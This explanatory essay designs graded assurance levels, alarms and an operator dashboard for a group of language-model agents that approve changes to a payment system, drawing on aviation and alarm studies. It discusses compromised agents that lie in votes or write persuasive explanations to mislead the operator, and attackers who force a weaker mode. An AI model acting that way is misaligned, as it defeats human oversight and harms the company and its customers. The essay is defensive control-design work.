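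In a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how pilots use the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route. One paper in the report has a pilot's question as its title, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Pilots have reason to ask this because automated systems can change mode without a command from them, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. Sarter and Woods warn that designers who add modes without helping people keep track of them create new kinds of error.

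A payment group with assurance levels would mostly change mode on its own, because it is meant to react to faults the operator has not noticed. The dashboard should therefore announce each change and keep it on screen until the operator acknowledges it. But acknowledgment is only weak evidence of understanding. One of the Air France pilots cancelled a general caution light after 40 seconds, and the investigators could not tell whether he did so by reflex or to stop the noise.

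### Experiments with graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm display, which also shows how likely a problem is. Participants in their experiment performed a tracking task while monitoring four numbers for signs of a problem. An automated monitor indicated the likelihood of a problem by colour or by a synthetic voice. The displays could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

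Later experiments tested how many levels are useful. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. While the students calculated orders, an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of them bad. The students had seconds to decide whether to repair each container, with only the alarm system to indicate its quality. Each alarm system raised 68 alerts, but the systems divided them into one, two or three kinds.

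| Display | Kind of alert | Share that were right | Alerts acted on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two levels | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Warning | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Higher warning | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Lower warning | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students whose displays had more warning levels made fewer wrong decisions, mainly because they repaired fewer good containers. Missing a bad container matters more for safety, but the number missed did not differ significantly between the displays. Students with four levels also seem to have used them as only two, since they treated the lower warnings like a green light and acted on most of the rest.

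Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this explanation by adding a stricter two-level alarm, which sounded only when the four-level display would have given a higher warning or above. This alarm was right 69% of the time. Among 59 participants, those who used it missed the fewest bad containers, even though the alarm by itself missed more than the other displays did. They acted on almost every alarm, while users of the other displays ignored many correct alerts.

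A rough calculation shows how this can happen. The first three rows below combine the response rates from the 2014 experiment with the share of alerts that were correct. The last row assumes that people act on every alarm.

| Display | Bad containers repaired, of 30 | Good containers repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two levels, sensitive | 16 | 22 |
| Three levels | 18 | 10 |
| Four levels | 20 | 9 |
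| Two levels, strict | 23 | 11 |

The strict alarm would be a poor choice for faults that must not be missed, because even attentive operators can miss a fault if the alarm doesn't sound. Zirk and colleagues consider four levels a good compromise in such cases. The experiment also had far more bad cases than most real systems do. An operator at a payment company can investigate an alarm before acting, which the students could not do.

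Other results are less favourable to graded alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots with a display that warned of nearby aircraft. Three alert levels brought no benefit over two. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) asked people to find knives, guns and other forbidden items in images of baggage. An automated aid gave either two messages ("danger" and "safe") or four, adding "warning" and "possible safe" for less certain cases.

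Zhou measured performance by sensitivity, a score that is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at separating dangerous bags from safe ones. When the aid was right 90% of the time, it scored 2.56 by itself. People who used it with two messages scored about 11% higher than that, but people who used it with the more informative four-message display scored only 1.87, worse than the aid alone. At 70% and 80% reliability, the difference between the displays was not significant. Each reliability group had only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the result is a good reason to test any graded display against a simpler one.

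### Reading uncertainty in cars and in chatbots

Drivers of automated cars face a problem closer to the operator's, because they must judge whether a working system will keep working. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) showed drivers in a simulator seven bars representing how well the car could drive itself. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster when necessary than drivers who didn't, and also spent more time on other activities, so a useful display can direct people's attention and also reduce how much of it the system needs.

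*Automation Transparency*, a later simulator study, also found that information about the car's uncertainty helped drivers adjust their trust and understand the situation. The drivers changed their behaviour according to several levels of uncertainty, so people don't always reduce a scale to two steps. However, the visual display increased their workload and interfered with their other assigned task. A payment operator with a busy screen may have the same problems.

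Drivers have a large advantage over the operator because, when the display shows rising uncertainty, they can look at the road and see the fog or the missing lane markings. The operator usually cannot see why five agents agree on a bad migration, and may have little evidence except what the agents have written about it.

That is risky because people tend to overrate what language models write. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence brought people's confidence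 closer to the model's and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The payment company should therefore not let the agents explain their own assurance level in free text. Even without malicious intent, an agent could write a long, persuasive argument that a lost check hardly matters. Engineers should write the message for each level in advance, and the software should fill in only the facts, such as the time and the name of the failed service. If the agents' explanations appear at all, they should be short and use wording tied to measured confidence, provided that the confidence is calibrated.

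### What the dashboard should show

Suppose the group has lost its test environment, so the risk that an approved change is wrong has risen from 0.2% to 2%, as in the earlier example. The dashboard could show this in at least five ways.

| What it shows | Example | What it helps with | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | "98% of approved changes are sound" | Comparing the risk with the cost of waiting | What has failed, and how large the increase is |
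| Frequency | "1 approved change in 50 is wrong, normally 1 in 500" | Seeing how much has changed | Which changes are most at risk |
| Named level | "Reversible changes only" | Recognising the state at a glance | The cause |
| Broken assumption | "Test environment offline since 14:05" | Finding and repairing the fault | The consequences |
| Forbidden actions | "Blocked: migrations and deletions" | Avoiding actions that are no longer safe | The risk of the actions still allowed |

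The percentage is probably the worst choice on its own. A fall from 99.8% to 98% looks trivial, although ten times as many changes are now wrong. The frequency makes the increase obvious, because it rises from 2 wrong changes in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000. Zirk and colleagues also used counts, telling participants how many right and wrong diagnoses each alarm had given. But in any format, the figure is only as reliable as the records used to calculate it, and the company may have few records from a level it rarely uses.

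The Air France display gave the crew consequences without the cause. Showing only the cause would have the opposite weakness, since the operator would have to work out under pressure what an offline test environment means for a migration that is due in ten minutes. None of these experiments compared all five formats, so any ranking is partly a matter of judgment. A short message that combines four of them seems best:

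"Reversible changes only since 14:05. Test environment offline. Migrations and deletions blocked. About 1 approved change in 50 is wrong, normally 1 in 500."

The message should also include the next step, such as restarting the environment, and a link to details. It should leave out the state of all seven agents, the quorum, the confidence scores and the last twenty votes. Engineers will need those later, but on the main screen they would distract the operator from the few facts needed now.

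### How many levels are enough

The experiments suggest that people ignore distinctions that don't affect what they do. Students with four levels could only repair a container or leave it alone, which would explain why many reduced the scale to two steps. A sensible rule for the payment group is to have a separate level only where the operator should act differently.

| Level | What the operator should do |
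| --- | --- |
| Any change | Continue other work |
| Reversible changes only | Restore the missing check, and watch the ledger for mistakes |
| Emergency repairs only | Review and sign each repair |
| No changes | Find out why the group has stopped, using another channel |

Four levels are reasonable here because the operator responds differently to each. Splitting the second into "slightly reduced" and "moderately reduced" would give the operator another name to remember without changing the response.

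Having few levels discards information. The group might be at the second level because the test environment is down or because two agents are silent, and these problems need quite different repairs. Operators can tell them apart by reading the line that names the broken assumption, so no extra levels are needed. Software can also use a finer scale than the one people see. For example, it might lower the limit on the value of a change in twenty small steps while the operator's screen shows the same level throughout.

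Differences within a level become a problem when conditions worsen slowly. Suppose the estimated fault rate of each agent rises from 0.2% to 1% over 16 days, by 0.05 percentage points a day, and the group drops a level only when the rate exceeds 1%. With a quorum of five, the group is by then more than a hundred times as likely to lose its safety guarantee as it was at the start. But the level is still the same, and the estimated fault rate never looked very different from the day before.

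The dashboard should compare today's value with the value at the last full review, because a comparison with yesterday's value will not reveal a gradual change. It should also show how long the group has before it reaches the next threshold at the current rate. After eight days, the message might be "fault rate three times higher than at the last review, limit in 8 days". This message should go in a daily summary, since an operator who received alarms for things that can wait a week would learn to ignore alarms.

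### Why false alarms make a level meaningless

How people respond to an alarm depends largely on how often it has been right. Zirk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the share of participants who acted on nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the share of true alarms rose from 50% to 90%. When fewer than 40% of alarms were true, far more people ignored almost all of them.

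Many alarms in the payment group would fall below that mark. Even the best outside check in the earlier example is right only 27% of the time when it flags a change. Out of 1,000 approved changes, it would flag 18 bad ones and 49 sound ones. If all 67 triggered the same red alarm, the operator would probably soon start dismissing the alarms.

A second check could first sort the 67 changes that failed. If it is as accurate as the first check and makes independent mistakes, about 19 of them would fail again, and 16 of those would be bad.

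(0.02 × 0.9²) / (0.02 × 0.9² + 0.98 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.87

An alarm that is right 87% of the time is worth interrupting the operator for. The other 48 changes include only about two bad ones, so the software can hold them for the operator to review together later in the day. This graded alarm has a different action for each grade and interrupts the operator 19 times instead of 67.

Alarms about the assurance level need even stricter limits, because real drops are rare and the software checks for them constantly. Suppose it checks once a minute, and one check in a thousand wrongly reports a drop. It would then raise about 43 false alarms a month. If there is one real drop a month, only about 2% of the alarms are true. Requiring two bad readings in a row would delay each alarm by a minute. It would reduce false alarms to about one every two years, but only if the errors in successive readings are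 independent. A broken sensor that gives the same wrong reading every minute would still cause a false alarm.

The software can restrict the group at the first bad reading and alert the operator at the second. Safety then doesn't depend on the delay before the alert, and a false reading causes only a minute's pause. Pilots rarely have that option. In alternate law, turbulence at cruising altitude can briefly set off the A330's stall warning even when the aircraft is in no danger. The BEA concluded that such warnings probably make the alarm less credible to crews, who almost never hear it in training.

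### Time to take over

An alarm that the operator believes and understands can still come too late. If the payment operator can take up to 10 minutes to notice it, 5 to understand it and 5 to act, approved changes have to stay in the queue for at least 20 minutes. The designers should base these figures on slow responses, such as when the operator is in a meeting, because a holding time based on the average response would be too short about half the time.

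An operator who supervises several groups may not reach them all in time. Suppose a network fault causes three groups to drop a level at once, and the operator takes 10 minutes to notice the alarms and another 10 to deal with each group. The operator finishes with the first group after 20 minutes, the second after 30 and the third after 40. A 30-minute hold gives plenty of time for one group but is too short for the third. Groups that share a network, a model or a supplier are likely to need attention at the same time, so the company cannot plan for just the average number of alarms.

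An operator who joins late needs different help from one who saw the problem develop. The Air France captain had to reconstruct a minute and a half of events from two frightened colleagues and conflicting instrument readings. A second operator in a similar position would benefit from a short timeline showing the last normal state, each change since then and the actions already tried. Software should record the timeline automatically, because the first operator will be too busy to write it.

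Unlike an aircraft, the payment group can usually stop and wait, so the operator's speed matters mainly during an emergency such as a theft, or when a bad change is already live. The designers should keep the number of such cases small and train operators specifically for them.

### A test of legibility

None of the experiments described here involved one person supervising a group of language-model agents. The alarm studies mostly used students who judged a rapid series of separate events, while the payment operator would watch a standing guarantee that might change a few times a month. Unlike the chemical containers and X-ray images in the experiments, agents can also argue, and a compromised agent can try to mislead the operator. The tendency to ignore unreliable alarms appears in enough studies that it very likely applies to this setting too. The best number of levels may differ, so the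 company needs to test its display on its own operators.

A display is legible if operators can pass three tests when the level changes:

1. They can state the current level.
2. They can say what the group no longer guarantees.
3. They choose the right action before the time runs out.

The crew of Air France 447 would have partly passed the first test, since one copilot read out the change to alternate law. They appear to have failed the second, because neither pilot acted as though the stall protection was gone, and they certainly failed the third. A company that tested only whether its operators could read the level off the screen would have judged that display a success.

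The tests should take place during ordinary work and without notice. Air France had trained the copilots for unreliable airspeed a few months before the accident, but in a simulator session with a known scenario and none of the messages that appeared on the night. According to the BEA, a crew can respond as designers expect only if the signs of trouble stand out, are credible and lead quickly to a diagnosis. The crew must also have practised the first actions until they are automatic, and no other signal should suggest a different action. A useful set of drills for the payment group would therefore include some awkward cases:

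- The dashboard stops receiving data while its last reading is still normal.
- The level drops for one reason, and a second fault appears during the repair.
- An agent sends a confident message that contradicts the displayed level.
- The alarm is false, and an unnecessary halt would delay an urgent repair.
- The level recovers by itself before the operator has found the cause.

In each drill, the company should run a copy of the system, record what the operator does, and only then ask about the level and the lost guarantee, because asking earlier would draw attention to the change. The operator passes only if they take the right action within the holding time and answer both questions correctly. An operator who takes the right action for the wrong reason may choose badly next time.

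A company needs 29 drills without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its operators fail fewer than one drill in ten, and 59 to show that they fail fewer than one in twenty. These figures assume independent drills, but an operator who has met a scenario before is no longer surprised by it. A small company could spread the drills over a year and vary them, and it should include whoever covers for the operator at night and during holidays.

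The company should also repeat some drills with a simple display that shows only "normal" or "stopped", and calculate what would have happened if nobody had intervened. If operators do no better with the graded display than with the simple one, the extra levels are not helping them. If operators keep failing at one level, the designers should first rewrite its message and test again, then merge the level into the stricter one below it if that doesn't work. The group would then stop approving some changes it could have handled safely, but operators would no longer rely on a guarantee they had misunderstood.

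## How would the parts work together, and how could they fail?

A company could combine the quorum, the outside checks and the dashboard into one design for the payment group. The version below is an illustration with assumed figures, and nobody has built or tested it.

### Four levels

| Level | Endorsements | Outside checks | What may go live | Message to the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
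| 1. Any change | Five of seven, or six if irreversible | Clean test environment and bank's ledger | Any approved change | "Normal. All changes allowed." |
| 2. Reversible changes only | Five of seven | Bank's ledger and a tested way to undo the change | One reversible change at a time | "Reversible changes only. Test environment offline. Migrations and deletions blocked." |
| 3. Proposals only | Votes are only advice | Operator compares each proposal with evidence the agents don't control | Emergency repairs that the operator signs | "Agents cannot release changes. Review and sign urgent repairs." |
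| 4. Hold | None accepted | None | Nothing; the last safe configuration stays in place | "All changes stopped. Find the cause using the second line." |

Level 1 guarantees that at most 0.3% of approved changes are wrong. Level 2 allows up to 3%, but only for changes that the operator can undo. Both levels assume that at most two agents lie, so if three are suspected of lying, the group must skip level 2. At level 3, nothing goes live without the operator's signature. This holds even if all seven agents lie, as long as the signing key and the server that releases changes are secure. Level 4 depends only on the server.

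The two limits come from the cost of a mistake. Suppose the company tolerates an expected loss of €150 per change, and a wrong change costs €50,000 if it is irreversible and €5,000 if it is reversible.

limit = tolerated loss / cost of a wrong change

This gives 0.3% for irreversible changes and 3% for reversible ones. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a similar middle level for AI agents, where actions must have human approval, be reversible, or come with a way to limit the harm.

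The level controller, a small conventional program, runs on a machine that the agents cannot alter and works out the current level. Every minute it sends the release server a signed message that expires after two minutes. If the controller crashes, its last message expires and the server holds all changes. The agents' reports can lower the level but never raise it, so three compromised agents cannot restore level 1 by voting for it.

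*GATE-DT* (Rajankar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest tested system. A language model proposes actions for an online shop, and a separate program with four levels of autonomy decides whether to allow them. In an emulated shop under simultaneous faults, attacks and heavy demand, the share of executed actions that broke safety rules fell from 8.8% to 1.9%, while the share of safe actions blocked rose from 0.9% to 4.1%. Rajankar and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the deciding program, and the payment group would have to assume the same about its level controller.

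### One incident, from start to finish

On a normal Monday, 2% of the changes the agents approve are wrong, almost always because all seven make the same mistake. The outside test reduces this to about 0.2%. Two failures then occur on the same afternoon.

| Time | Event | Estimated share of wrong changes | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 14:00 | Normal operation | 0.2% | 1 |
| Monday 14:06 | Test environment has failed two readings | 2% | 2 |
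| Monday 16:30 | Supplier updates the agents' shared model | Unknown | 3 |
| Monday 21:00 | Engineers finish testing the new model | 5% | 3 |
| Tuesday 10:00 | Test environment has worked for an hour | 0.55% | 2 |
| Thursday 10:00 | Company has restored and retested the old model | 0.2% | 1 |

At 14:06, the 2% risk would mean an expected loss of €1,000 for an irreversible change but €100 for a reversible one. Requiring all seven endorsements would not help, because the agents share nearly all of these errors.

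At 16:30, nobody knows the new error rate. The level falls because the old estimate is for a model that the group no longer uses. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, would demote an agent once tests or live results show that a measure has worsened, for example after a model upgrade. In this incident, waiting for the test results would have left the group at level 2 for four and a half hours with an error rate above the limit.

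The 5% figure comes from 300 past changes that the updated agents approved, of which 15 were wrong. The true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* carries such ranges through to an estimate for the whole system, and the level controller should likewise use the pessimistic end of the range.

When the test environment returns, the earlier Bayes calculation gives a risk of about 0.55% after a passed test, or 0.9% if the agents' true error rate is 8%. Both are low enough for level 2 but not for level 1. The calculation assumes that the test catches 90% of the new model's mistakes, as it did with the old model. If it catches only 70%, the risk at the 5% error rate is 1.6%. The engineers should first run the test on the 15 known mistakes, although so few cases can reveal only a large drop in the share it catches.

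The company would need to check about 1,000 changes without finding an error to show with 95% confidence that the new model meets the 0.3% limit. At 20 changes a day, that would take 50 days. Restoring the old model is much faster, if the supplier still offers it, so the company should insist on a contract that lets it keep an old version for some months after each update.

### Quick to fall, slow to recover

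The level controller follows five rules:

1. One bad reading from a check pauses all releases for a minute, and a second lowers the level. Proof that an agent has signed conflicting votes lowers it immediately.
2. The level can fall several steps at once but rises only one step at a time.
3. Only evidence collected after the fault counts towards recovery.
4. A check must give 30 good readings in a row, one per minute, before the group can rely on it again.
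5. The operator approves each rise after someone has found the cause of the fault.

The first four rules resemble the switching rule in Simplex, which also makes returning to the advanced controller harder than leaving it. Rajankar and colleagues' system cut an agent's authority within 61 milliseconds of detecting a problem, but took 56 to 118 seconds to restore it fully after the disruption ended.

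Without the fourth rule, the group might flap (switch back and forth between levels). *JW-ASTClaw* (2026), a control system for a solar telescope, leaves its full mode after three failed connections to a language model and returns after one success. If such a system tested a connection every minute and half the tests failed at random, it would leave full mode about 90 times a day. This may do little harm at the telescope, where separate safety checks cover every command, but a payment operator would soon stop reading the messages.

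The rules can make a group drop a level unnecessarily even when a check is working properly. If one reading in a hundred fails at random, getting 30 good ones in a row takes 35 minutes on average. A group that dropped a level after every bad reading would spend about a quarter of its time at the lower level. Requiring two bad readings before a drop cuts this to about 0.3%. *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends choosing such thresholds as an explicit trade-off among missed problems, false alarms, delay and the work they create for people.

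Flapping can also cause new failures. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a case at the cloud provider in October 2025. New servers entered service before their network settings had arrived, so their health checks alternated between failing and passing. The alternating results overloaded the health-check system, which then took working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic response. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in such a case. Similarly, after three drops in a day, the payment group could stay at the lower level until the operator investigates, but a harmless intermittent fault at night could then block changes until morning.

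### Attackers who force a weaker mode

Web browsers once had a fallback that attackers could trigger. If a server did not respond properly to a request for an encrypted connection, many browsers retried with older versions of the encryption protocol, down to the obsolete SSL 3.0. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) showed that an attacker who controlled the network could block the newer versions and then exploit a flaw in SSL 3.0 to steal login cookies. The attack needed an average of 256 requests per byte, or about 4,100 for a 16-byte secret.

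An attacker could similarly exploit the payment group's fallback by blocking the test environment. Bad reversible changes would then go live, though the test would have caught nine in ten of them. Level 2 forbids migrations, so the attacker could not get one released this way. Browsers lacked this protection because they sent the same passwords and cookies over SSL 3.0 as over newer versions. A lower level should always permit fewer actions, rather than the same actions with weaker checks.

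Möller and colleagues recommended that browsers mark each retry as a fallback. A server that supports a newer version can then refuse the connection because the fallback was unnecessary. In the payment group, the level controller could check over a second route whether the test environment is still running. If it is, someone may be blocking the first route, and the group should drop to level 3. The second route costs money to maintain, and an ordinary network fault will sometimes look like an attack and stop reversible changes needlessly.

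The browser remedy fails if either side lacks the update. Likewise, one old script that can release changes without checking the level would defeat the whole design.

Some attackers may prefer level 3, where one tired person replaces seven agents and a test. Requiring a second person to sign repairs that affect large sums would help, but would slow them down. No rule can fully prevent an attacker from forcing a halt.

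### Fallbacks that overload what remains

A metastable failure is one that continues after its original cause has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) introduced a general framework for such failures, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 of them at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the 22. Programs that receive no answer send their requests again, and the extra requests keep the system too busy to answer.

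In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait 5 seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. A ten-minute surge then raises the load to 15 requests a second. If the server's queue can hold 150 requests, the system stays overloaded after the surge ends, but if the queue can hold only 35, it recovers. This is probably because a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so clients give up and retry before the server reaches their requests, while a full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, which is within the clients' 5-second wait.

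At level 3, the operator can become overloaded the way a server can. Suppose agents submit 2.5 proposals an hour, the operator can review 4 an hour, and agents revise and resubmit any proposal that has waited four hours. Once more than 16 proposals are waiting, agents resubmit each new one at least once before the operator reaches it. The operator then receives at least 5 an hour and falls further behind, even if the original fault is over.

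Limiting the queue to 12 proposals would prevent this, and so would replacing the old version of a proposal in the queue instead of adding the new one behind it. With a limit, the group has to turn some proposals away, so the company should reserve a few places for urgent repairs. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that serving original requests before retries can also eliminate this kind of failure, without the delay that longer waits between retries would add.

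Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace metastable failures to components that disturb one another as each acts to restore order. In the payment group, the level controller lowers the level when the operator's reviews fall behind, and the lower level then sends the operator more work. They propose postponing the disruptive actions until the rest of the system has settled. The level controller could therefore ignore review delays that could be due to its last change of level, though it would then react more slowly to a real second fault.

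Recovery can continue long after the original fault is repaired, as it did in the AWS outage. Engineers had repaired the fault by 2:25 a.m., but another system then had to renew its records of a very large number of servers at once. The renewals took so long that they expired before the system could finish. The engineers had no recovery procedure for this situation. They had to limit incoming work and restart machines, and the system did not catch up until 5:28 a.m.

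### Approvals and estimates that are out of date

The same outage began with a check that went out of date. A program confirmed that its list of network addresses was newer than the one in use, but then ran into long delays. By the time it applied the list, another program had installed a newer one, which the old list overwrote. A clean-up process then deleted the old list, which left the database service with no addresses.

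The payment group would make a similar mistake if it approved a migration at 14:00 and released it at 14:10, after the level had fallen. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. If an agent places a trade under version 41 and its trading limit then falls, the version becomes 42 and the system rejects the waiting trade. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker. The payment group's release server could compare version numbers at release, but each time the level rose or fell, the queued changes would go back for a new vote.

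Estimates need expiry dates too. Rajankar and colleagues varied the maximum age of the data on which their system could act.

| Maximum age of data | Executed actions that were unsafe | Safe actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 5 seconds | 7.5% | 0.7% |

The payment company should set each time limit separately, because stock levels in a busy shop change within seconds, while an agent's error rate may stay the same for weeks. A signed level might last two minutes, a successful test restore one day, and an estimate of shared errors 30 days or until the next model update, whichever comes first. Shorter limits mean more testing and more time at lower levels.

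### When the reduced level becomes normal

Huang and colleagues point out that companies often choose to run systems in a vulnerable state because it is cheaper. For example, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

Level 2 encourages the same habit. Suppose the test environment is expensive to repair and the group works without it for a month, applying 15 reversible changes a day. About nine of the month's changes will be wrong, instead of one. No single day will look alarming, and staff may start splitting migrations into small steps that they can label reversible.

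*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running groups of agents, has the software record a degraded mode so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation. A record alone probably won't change behaviour, so level 2 should also have a time limit. After five working days, a manager outside the team that needs the changes would have to approve an extension, or the group would drop to level 3. The limit may block useful work at a bad moment, and a manager who is asked every week may start approving extensions by habit. Allowing at most two extensions would prevent this but would also force the company to pay for the repair.

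### The case for simply stopping

Engineers at Amazon have argued against designs of this kind for years. *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006) treats the number of modes as one of the most important measures of a distributed system's complexity. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* adds that fallbacks are hard to test, run only when something has already gone wrong, and can hide mistakes for years. Around 2001, Amazon's shopping site kept delivery times in a cache on each web server. If the cache failed, the server asked the main database directly. This worked for months until all the caches failed at about the same time. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages without delivery times. Instead, the servers' requests locked up the database, which took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide.

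The four-level design has nine transitions to test, six down and three up, while a payment group with only two states, normal and stopped, has two. Rajankar and colleagues' results also suggest that the levels may add little. When they kept the agent permanently at the highest level, the rate of unsafe actions rose only from 1.9% to 2.5%. Removing the strict gate that can refuse individual actions raised the rate to 8.4%.

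Part of the reply is that most of the levels are not fallbacks as Amazon uses the term, meaning a different mechanism for achieving the same result. Level 2 uses the same voting and release software as level 1 but permits less. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* even recommends reducing service in some cases, for example by storing customers' updates in a queue while the main database is down.

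Level 3 is a true fallback, because the operator takes over the agents' work. AWS advises using a fallback as often as possible if a system cannot avoid having one. So the operator could handle one randomly chosen change a day by the level 3 procedure, which would take perhaps 15 minutes.

Stopping also has its own dangers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is supporting a person and cannot safely freeze. A payment system under attack may need a repair within minutes. If the official process offers no way to release one, staff will probably find an unofficial way with no checks.

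This justifies level 3 more clearly than level 2. Applying a reversible change now, at a 2% risk, has an expected cost of €100. Waiting until the test environment is back reduces that to €10. Level 2 is therefore worth using only when delaying a change would cost more than €90. A company whose changes can nearly always wait should probably start with levels 1, 3 and 4, and add level 2 only if its records show that delays are expensive.

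### Testing whether the design really degrades gracefully

Engineers can inject progressively larger faults into a copy of the system to test whether small faults cause only small losses and whether the dashboard reports those losses accurately. They could silence one agent, then two, then three, and repeat the test by instructing the agents to lie instead. To test shared errors, they could give all seven agents the same misleading document for a growing share of the changes. At each step, they would plot the actual harm and the risk shown on the dashboard.

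Suppose the dashboard keeps showing an old estimate while shared errors increase. If the outside test works as before, the calculation gives these results:

| Wrong changes among those the agents approve | Wrong changes after the outside test | Risk shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.55% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

The harm rises smoothly, but the design fails the test because the final risk is about 13 times what the dashboard shows, so an operator would have no reason to act. The legibility test described earlier can then establish whether operators respond correctly when the dashboard shows the correct risk.

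Lying agents are likely to produce a cliff, where a small increase in the dose causes a large jump in harm. With a quorum of five, the cliff comes at the third liar. The level controller can reduce the jump only by detecting the liars, so engineers should run the test both with careless liars and with liars that leave no evidence. If the cliff remains when the liars leave no evidence, the company should say so in the guarantee.

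Existing test suites provide many of the necessary tools but rarely test enough levels of fault. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares agents only at fault rates of 0% and 20%, so it cannot show whether performance drops suddenly somewhere in between. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) covers ten kinds of fault in five agent systems and pairs each faulty run with a fault-free run on the same input, which makes it easier to tell what the fault changed. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) focuses on faults in the messages between agents. Rajankar and colleagues tested several disruptions separately and together but did not increase any of them step by step.

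*When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends another comparison, in which researchers remove the interaction between agents and see whether the harm remains. For the payment group, this means repeating each dose with agents that vote without reading each other's messages. If the harm disappears, the discussion was spreading the error.

Tests should also bring the dose back down. In a metastable failure, the harm stays high after engineers remove the fault, so a test that only increases the dose would miss it. Isaacs and colleagues' simulation included half an hour of normal load after the surge, and only that period showed which queue could recover.

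Testing eight doses of one kind of fault would take 2,400 runs, with 300 planted bad changes at each dose, the number needed earlier to show an error rate below 1%. Combinations of faults would take many more. Isaacs and colleagues reduce testing time by searching for possible cliffs with a mathematical model that takes seconds, checking the suspicious settings in a simulation that takes minutes, and running slow tests on real systems only for the few settings that still look dangerous. A mathematical model of language-model agents would be much less accurate than one of a queue, so the payment company would have to run more of the slow tests. It should concentrate them just below and just above each threshold at which the level is supposed to change.
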